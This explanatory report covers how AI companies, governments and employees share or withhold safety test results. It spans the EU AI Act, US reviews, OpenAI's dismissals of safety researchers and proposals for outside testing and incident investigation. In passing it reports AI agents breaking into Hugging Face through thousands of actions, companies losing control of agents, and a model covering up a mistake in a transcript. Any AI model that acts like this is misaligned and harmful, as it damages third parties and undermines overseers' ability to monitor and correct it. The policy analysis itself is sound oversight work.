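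Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to keep it secure. This duty of confidentiality makes it reasonable to demand unredacted reports, since companies would be reluctant to give their transcripts to an office that might publish them. It also means outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Office reads the reports carefully.

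The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

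### Early access for the US government

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the government is in practice running a licensing system.

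Companies now have a strong incentive to show the government their test results, because officials have shown they can stop a release. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the standard it has to meet, and so can its critics. In early November, however, the administration was refusing to release information on the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So when a model is released after a government review, the public doesn't know which tests it passed or whether the review set any standard for passing.

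### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The commitments are voluntary. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

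The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (a Reuters story) and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls that stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

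As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government. Suppose the invented company's auditor discovers in March 2027 that the biology filter was off for five weeks rather than three. The auditor tells the company, and the board committee may hear of it. The company could tell no one else and still have met every deadline.

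A company can also choose an undemanding auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article about what its headline calls a giant loophole in the deal, Avani Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a stricter rule on who may do the work, but her question is fair because a company could hire a firm with no experience of testing for biological risks and still meet the December deadline.

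The audits could still turn out well. Nvidia makes the chips that other developers train on and has had much less outside review than Anthropic, so even a private audit would be new for Nvidia.

### Does telling a government inform anyone else?

A good argument for letting companies report to officials in confidence is that officials can act on details that would be unsafe to publish. Suppose the invented company finds that its model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. Publishing the method would give instructions to anyone who wanted to make a dangerous virus, while announcing only that such a method exists would alarm people without helping them. An official with the full details could take them privately to the synthesis companies, which could protect the public by fixing their screening before anyone else learned of the weakness.

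This works only if the officials understand what they receive and have the power to use it. The European AI Office can order a company to act. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters like earthquakes and wildfires. It must review the incident reports that developers send it and may pass them on to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a deployment. It also receives summaries, which might leave out the details that confidentiality was meant to let developers share safely.

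Governments also withhold test results, sometimes for worse reasons than companies do. *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (WIRED, 2025) describes one case. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took part in a two-day exercise in which a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data, and showed that parts of NIST's own testing guidance were too vague to use. NIST wrote a report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

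None of Anthropic's four grounds for redaction obviously covers that decision. A list of working attacks might have needed editing, but the criticism of the guidance would have helped every company trying to follow it. The government had the test results, while developers elsewhere presumably kept using guidance that the testers had found inadequate.

The federal testing centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiated the Accord with the companies and has promoted their industry, and nobody can compare its decisions with test results that it keeps secret. However, informal reporting doesn't show that anyone has altered or suppressed a result.

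Officials may also receive less than they ask for. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has tested the state's claims yet. If they are true, California obtained less information about the attack by subpoena than METR did by invitation, with access to 1,300 transcripts.

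The lawsuit is based on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to its cover page, which does not cite SB 53. The complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned that number through the government's lawsuit rather than through SB 53.

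## What happens when an employee shares results without permission?

Employees often know about an alarming test score or a failed safeguard long before any official does. The consequences of sharing this information without permission depend on their contract, whom they tell and how their employer reacts. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees risked losing a lot of money for criticising the company, even if they revealed no secrets.

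### OpenAI's exit contracts

AI companies normally have new employees sign a non-disclosure agreement, which still binds them after they leave. OpenAI also asked departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause. Vox reported in May 2024 that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the contract forbade signers from revealing that it existed.

The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that, after some pushback, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the non-disparagement terms, which banned them from criticizing the company. OpenAI did not withdraw the duty to keep its secrets. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed anything.

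The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's contracts. They accused the company of requiring staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

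In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that worked on controlling future, more capable models, officially because of a leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the case, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the document was about future safety and security measures, and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it with three outsiders for feedback. He said that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI and that, when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

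He thought the real reason for his firing was a different document, an internal memo on how well OpenAI protected its models and research secrets from foreign spies. He had sent it to the board after a major security incident and received a formal warning from human resources. He said OpenAI later told him that, without the memo, he would have received a warning for the leak and kept his job. Mowshowitz concluded that if this was true, OpenAI had punished him for informing its directors.

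An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She did not address the remark he attributed to the company, and nobody has published a record of the meeting. His account and OpenAI's could both be partly true, because a company can have a genuine complaint about a leak and still punish it more harshly when the employee has annoyed the executives.

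### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The OpenAI employees who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

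1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. They will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let employees raise these concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
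4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial because it covers confidential information. The signers accepted that employees should avoid releasing more than necessary and should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one existed. But somebody has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. A company that makes this decision can always say it is still looking into the matter, while leaving it to the employee means the company has to accept that anyone dissatisfied with its answer may publish.

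BGR's *Whistleblowers Might Be The Best Way To Keep Us Safe From AI* quotes the letter's main legal argument, that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". This was a good argument at the time because many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. If an employee had found that a model without safeguards outscored virologists, the finding would have been alarming, but no law forbade a company to own such a model or to keep quiet about it.

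Critics, including Platformer in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, complained that the signers called the company reckless but gave few details. The complaint is fair, since readers can't judge a danger that nobody describes, but the signers argued that their contracts prevented them from describing it.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed out that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither was the independent organisation the letter had asked for, and members of OpenAI's own board led the committee.

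One signer, William Saunders, made the argument to the US Senate in September 2024, asking for legal protection and "a clear point of contact" in government (Saunders, 2024). An engineer who wants to report a faulty biology filter may not know which agency handles such problems, or whether anyone there would understand the report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside reviewer. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

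A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. In the letter and in posts on the social network X, each described the reason OpenAI had given.

| | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
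| Korbak | Contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Balesni | An agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and never shared intellectual property |
| Wang | Written arguments that models are safe | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

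Wang's case seems different in kind because it doesn't involve telling anyone outside. By her account, the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had dismissed the three researchers after "a thorough investigation" found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told NPR that each of them had broken policies more than once and that the problems went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment,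 NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

More details came out later in the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution when discussing secrets, but they can also help people hide leaks. Without the messages, the researchers may be unable to prove that the chats were harmless.

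### What is known about the October dismissals

Both sides agree on more of the facts than their statements suggest. Korbak and Balesni communicated with outside safety organisations, which was part of their work. Balesni passed on written material after editing it himself. Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether any of this broke a rule and how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time" because it had never had a similar investigation. Their account is plausible, because the investigation grew well beyond its original plan. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed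 with their recommendations, which is slightly at odds with the claim that the rules were already clear.

OpenAI's motive is also disputed. Balesni believes that the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points to the timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators on 12 September, and its president had signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Two days later, the company dismissed its contact for one of those evaluators. The timing looks bad but doesn't establish a motive, because a company can want to share information with METR and still object to an employee deciding alone what to share.

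OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the three were suspected of leaking model designs. If either report is right, the case may not involve safety test results. The researchers deny leaking a story about a new model design to The Information, but they have not published the material that Balesni shared or the messages that Korbak sent.

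Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, including the former employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would not give the details to the researchers themselves. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the researchers directly with any specific concern.

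The lack of detail also affects current employees. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed somebody for sending a friend a diagram of its servers, other employees would know not to do that and could keep talking to METR. Because they don't know what the offence was, cautious employees will avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations that OpenAI wants them to have. The researchers reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is the impression of people with a stake in the matter, but it is what one would expect.

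Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but that description does not establish whether the three legally qualify as whistleblowers.

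### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, whose reporting duties apply to the companies themselves, also has a section on employees. It forbids a developer of the largest models to punish a "covered employee" for certain reports, or to use a contract or policy to prevent them. The section has three main conditions:

- **Who is covered:** an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most other staff fall outside it, as do contractors.
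- **What they must believe:** that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They need reasonable cause for the belief, but they don't have to be right.
- **Whom they may tell:** the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, somebody with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

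The condition about belief partly addresses the concern in the "Right to Warn" letter, because it lets an employee report a danger that isn't illegal. But the danger has to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also makes such cases easier for employees to win. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This would matter a great deal in a dispute like October's, in which the company and the employees give different reasons for the dismissals. The three researchers could not rely on this rule for their contact with METR. They might be able to if they had also warned a superior at OpenAI about a catastrophic risk and could show that the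 warning contributed to their dismissals.

A separate California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. It covers many more people than SB 53 does, but the employee must suspect a breach.

A company might sue an employee for disclosing a trade secret, as well as dismiss them. Under a 2016 federal statute, people, including contractors, are immune from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't prevent dismissal, and it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which is the weakness criticized in the 2024 letter.

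The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and reveals a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. Since August 2026, those areas have included the AI Act. People may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They may also go public in some cases, such as when they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or when they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The directive works through national laws for people who work in Europe, so an engineer fired in San Francisco probably could not use it to get her job back.

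Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report, inside the company or to the federal government, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths. The bill does not appear to have become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

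### One mistake, reported three ways

In the invented example from earlier, a company's biology filter was off for five weeks, but its risk report gives three. Four engineers know the true figure, and one of them tells her manager. The manager thanks her, but the company publishes the report without correcting it. She now considers telling someone else.

| She tells | California law | Federal trade-secret immunity | EU directive, if she works in Europe |
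|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Probably protects her | Applies, if she does it in confidence to report a suspected breach | Protects her |
| An outside reviewer | Does not protect her | Does not apply, unless the reviewer is a lawyer | Probably doesn't protect her |
| A journalist | Does not protect her | Does not apply | Protects her in some circumstances |

If she goes to California's Attorney General, the company could argue that she isn't a covered employee, because her job is to keep the routing system running and not to manage catastrophic risks. The state's general law would then be her best protection, provided she reasonably suspects a breach. She probably does, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Telling her manager first strengthened her later report, since the company can't easily claim it made an honest mistake after she had pointed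 it out. The trade-secret immunity would also let her explain to the Attorney General how the routing system works, which she may need to do to prove her point.

She might prefer to tell the outside reviewer who is checking the risk report. This looks like the best choice in practice, because the reviewer already has the full report, understands what the filter does, can ask the company for its records, and has promised to keep its secrets. An official in the Attorney General's office may have none of these advantages. But if the company hasn't authorised her to talk to the reviewer, it can dismiss her for doing so.

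In a comment on the October dismissals quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on AI law and policy, wrote that California protects reports to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not give his reasons there, but one difficulty is that any group can call itself an AI safety organisation, so a law that protected disclosures to METR would have to define which other groups deserved the same trust.

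What happens depends on whether the company authorised the sharing. If it has appointed the engineer as a contact for the reviewer, as OpenAI appointed Korbak, she isn't sharing anything without permission. But an appointment seldom specifies every subject she may discuss. She and the company could reasonably disagree about whether it covers a correction to the report or only the reviewer's questions.

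A journalist could publicize the mistake faster than anyone else. In California, these laws would not protect the engineer if she went to one, and the company could dismiss her and sue her for breach of contract. In Europe, she might have some protection if she had told the authorities first and they had done nothing. She would find it harder to argue that there was an imminent danger, because the company has already repaired the filter. The European rules are slightly odd because they protect some disclosures to a newspaper, which may publish the details, while a confidential conversation with an expert reviewer seems to count as neither reporting to the authorities nor going public.

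She could try to stay anonymous in any of these cases. But only four people know that the filter was off for five weeks, so the company would have few suspects.

### Reporting inside the company

For most employees, the first step is to report the concern inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches, to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report that accuses them.

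Some companies had similar arrangements before the law required them. In October 2024 Anthropic promised its staff a way to anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the responsible safety officer. Reports about that officer would go to the board. A channel for reporting policy breaches can miss dangers that the policy's writers didn't foresee. The biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms stayed off for eleven months, which could have happened without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

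Anthropic's 2026 policy protects employees who criticize the company more than those who share confidential information. Its limits on non-disparagement clauses meet most of the first principle in the "Right to Warn" letter. The policy doesn't meet the fourth principle, because an employee who published a redacted passage after every internal complaint had failed would still be breaking her contract.

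OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. That is to OpenAI's credit, because outsiders can't compare policies they can't read. But the institute later judged that Meta's reasonable policy had lost much of its value because of how the company treated critics. The same can happen at other companies, because employees pay attention to what happened to the last person who complained.

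An internal channel also works only if somebody is willing to act on the warnings. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the account is accurate, an anonymous hotline would not have helped, because the two employees had already reached the right people through the correct channel and the company still didn't fix the problem in time.

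### The employer's case

Companies have good reasons not to let each employee decide what to release. One is a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each release something on their own, the decision falls to whoever is most convinced that releasing it is a good idea, even if everyone else disagrees.

Suppose 200 employees can read a passage that explains how a jailbreak works, and each has a 99.5 percent chance of recognizing that it is too dangerous to publish. If they judge independently, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one gets it wrong. That person could be well-meaning and careful, and nobody could take the passage back once it was published.

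Employees can also misjudge what is sensitive because they lack some of the relevant information. Balesni removed the details he considered sensitive, as Aschenbrenner did with his document in 2023, and both may have done it well. But an engineer who removes a model's name from a chart might leave in a number that lets a rival work out how much computing power the company used. Someone who knows what rivals already have is more likely to notice this, which is a good reason to have a second person check the material.

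These arguments are strongest against publishing the lower layers of a test result, such as the questions, transcripts and working jailbreaks. They are much weaker against telling somebody that the filter was off for five weeks, because that fact gives an attacker no instructions and is even less useful once the filter works again. They are weaker still when the employee tells only an official or a reviewer who has promised confidentiality, because any mistake the employee makes then reaches one careful person instead of everybody.

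OpenAI relies more on the argument about trust. In an October statement quoted by ABC News, the company described "a high degree of trust" as essential to its work. Employees who suspect a colleague of passing on their messages will write less down, hold smaller meetings and restrict access to documents. The testing team might stop sharing early results with the engineers, including the four who could have corrected the report. Leaks can therefore lead to fewer employees seeing test results, which makes it less likely that anyone notices a problem.

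OpenAI also had reason to be nervous that autumn. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. After such a scare, a company will look closely at private chats with outsiders and at staff who have opened an executive's email, and it may be less willing to accept an innocent explanation.

The three researchers also value trust, but they argue that it requires a different approach. Safety staff, in their view, must be able to work closely with each other and with outside experts, because the people nearest to a risk can't always solve it alone. Korbak's job shows the difficulty. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack properly only if somebody at OpenAI answered its questions quickly and in detail, and the more freely that person answered, the more likely he was to disclose something that OpenAI would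 later decide was secret.

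## Which proposals would let more be shared without giving secrets away?

Korbak had to judge, message by message, what he could tell METR, and OpenAI later decided that he had judged wrongly. Several proposals would set rules in advance for who may see which part of a result, how long it may stay secret, and what a company may cut from someone else's report. A few pilots use some of these ideas, but none of the ideas is in general use.

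### Matching the detail to the reader

In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a post that starts with what companies should share rather than what they should remove from a finished report. The summary in METR's *Updates* describes it as METR's views on the information "relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk". In 2026, METR followed it with a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways their developers can't stop or correct.

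In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. Graded disclosure would extend this proposal by giving each reader the parts of a result that he or she can use. For the invented virus-culture test, the public would get both scores and the number of questions, government biologists would also get a sample of the questions, and an outside reviewer would read the transcripts. This answers the objection that publication is irreversible, because the company never publishes the dangerous parts.

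Graded disclosure can fail if the company alone assigns the grades, because a cautious security officer can always give a fact a more restrictive grade. The versions for different audiences can also diverge, as Anthropic's public and private accounts of its acceleration did. Outsiders learned of that difference only because METR had read both accounts. At least one independent reader therefore needs access to every version.

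How much the public grade should contain depends on whether a trusted reader's verdict can replace the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's pilot with four companies, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it can't yet, because the science of loss of control is too young. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Accountants agree on what a correct balance sheet is, so an accountant can certify one without publishing every invoice.

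Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work within a company, try to verify or falsify its safety claims, and report the outcome publicly. Cotra's objection applies to this plan, but the plan might also help to meet it, since a company has to write down a definite claim before anybody can test it. An evaluator can refute "Our monitors cover every internal use of the model" with one counterexample, but can't do the same for "Our model is aligned." For claims of the second kind, Cotra seems right that other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it.

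The most radical proposal would abolish the grades. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project for a treaty between the United States and China under which everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, and anyone could run any experiment. That would deal with the commercial objection, because no company would lose an advantage that its rivals kept. But the plan depends on an arms-control deal that doesn't exist, and it would make the hazard of biological transcripts worse.

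### Three levels of access for outside testers

Companies and testers often mean different things by "access". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that both sides can state which a tester had.

| Level | Access to the model | What the tester learns about the company's own tests | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it, with and without safeguards, and read its reasoning | Assertions, such as whether any internal results conflict | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
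| 2 | Also retrain it on the tester's data and see the probabilities behind its words | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels build on a scale of minimal, substantial and comprehensive information, but they don't follow it exactly. A level 1 tester gets minimal information about the company's tests but substantial information about its filters (their design and figures on how well they work). The tester gets more about the filters because the European code of practice expects outside testers to judge whether safeguards work.

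For results too dangerous to share freely, the paper suggests redacting sensitive details that are "not core to evaluation results", giving high-risk reports only to testers with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. It also borrows precautions from industries where inspectors routinely see secrets, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that shut off automatically. A tester can also work through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. These precautions address fears of leaks and theft fairly well, but they do less to stop a tester who works for several companies from unintentionally carrying know-how from one to another.

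The redaction rule works for a pathogen's name in a transcript, but it fails when a detail is both sensitive and central, as the growth in effective compute was in Anthropic's pilot report. In that case, the only remedy is to show the detail to someone trustworthy.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester with only a few days can't make use of extra documents, so a company could share many of them and still learn little from the test. In January 2026 they thought level 2 access was clearly within reach, but they knew of no company that had given outsiders level 3 access to the workings of a closed model. The levels also describe only what a tester may see, so a level 3 tester who has signed OpenAI's Supplier wording might still be unable to tell the public anything.

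Cryptography might eventually allow some checks without a trusted reader. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A company might use one to prove that none of the sixty virus-culture questions appear in its training set, without revealing either. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The proof would also cover only the data the company supplied, so someone would still have to establish that this was the real training set.

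### A form that makes omissions visible

Readers rarely notice what a system card omits. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, would make omissions easier to see. If every company fills in the same form, a missing number leaves an empty box, and a journalist with no training in virology can ask about it.

The standard comes with a three-page template, which mostly covers how a company ran a test: which version of the model was tested, how the testers drew out its best performance, how they marked the answers and how human experts did. Charnock and colleagues regard it as evidence that developers can describe their methods more thoroughly without publishing anything that poses a security risk. The broad claim that biology is too dangerous to report on in detail is therefore false for most of the template.

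The invented company could fill in the whole form truthfully even if its test questions were too easy to measure weapons risk, so readers would still need a few harmless sample questions and an outside biologist to confirm that they were typical.

Forms also suit some subjects better than others. A form can record a biology test's questions, score and human baseline, but a transcript in which a model covers up a mistake has none of these. A company that wanted to look transparent could answer every question about virology and withhold such a transcript.

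### Investigators who don't work for the company

A form doesn't help when a model does real damage, because nobody planned the test. METR therefore proposed on 28 July 2026 that companies log cases in which AI agents misbehave and open the worst to in-depth investigations that independent researchers would lead or at least review. OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, and OpenAI took at least a week from the first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

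An investigation would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived anyone or colluded. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would remove it. Investigators would need to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. For the deepest inquiries, they would have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changed.

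METR's investigation at OpenAI the following month covered much of the first task but could do far less of the second, because the agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training.

Air-accident investigation is a natural model. Under international rules, a government body investigates a crash to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. It normally produces a preliminary report within thirty days and aims to finish within a year. METR likewise suggests that a narrow early inquiry could establish basic facts while a full inquiry takes weeks or months.

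The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not release cockpit sound recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. Investigators could likewise withhold an AI agent's full raw reasoning and publish the parts that bear on the incident. Relevance would then determine what is shared, rather than a fixed limit like the thirty excerpts OpenAI allowed METR. US law also keeps the board's final report out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule might make an AI company less afraid of what investigators would write.

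AI investigators would have one advantage over aviation investigators, who can't repeat a crash to see what varies. A company can rerun a model as often as it likes, if it has kept the right version and can recreate the setting.

Outside investigators can't compel an AI company to cooperate, whereas the NTSB can issue subpoenas and an airline can't decline its investigations. There is also a shortage of investigators. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents, and assigning three people to each for two months would take 22 person-years. Somebody has to choose the few cases that deserve that much work, and if the company chooses, it can pass over the ones that would embarrass it most.

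### Publishing later

Some information is kept secret only for a limited time. Security researchers commonly give software makers ninety days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline works because the maker knows the details will come out whether or not it has fixed the flaw. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, also began naming the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving the technical details.

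AI companies could copy both steps by promptly announcing that a finding exists and setting a date to publish the rest. Delay works for a jailbreak, which loses most of its value to attackers once the company has blocked it. It also works for many trade secrets. For example, an estimate of how fast a company was advancing two years ago would help a rival very little. Delay would not help with the virus-culture marking key, which stays dangerous.

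The comparison with software fails in one important respect, because the person who finds a software flaw usually sets the deadline, while an AI company that tests its own model would be setting a deadline for itself. The company could also tie the deadline, as in OpenAI's contracts, to the release of the tested version, which may never happen. Counting from the day the tester gets the result would avoid that second problem.

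Delay has a drawback even when the company keeps its promises. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration came out 83 days after Anthropic's report, which is long enough for a legislature to vote on a bill.

### What a better contract would say

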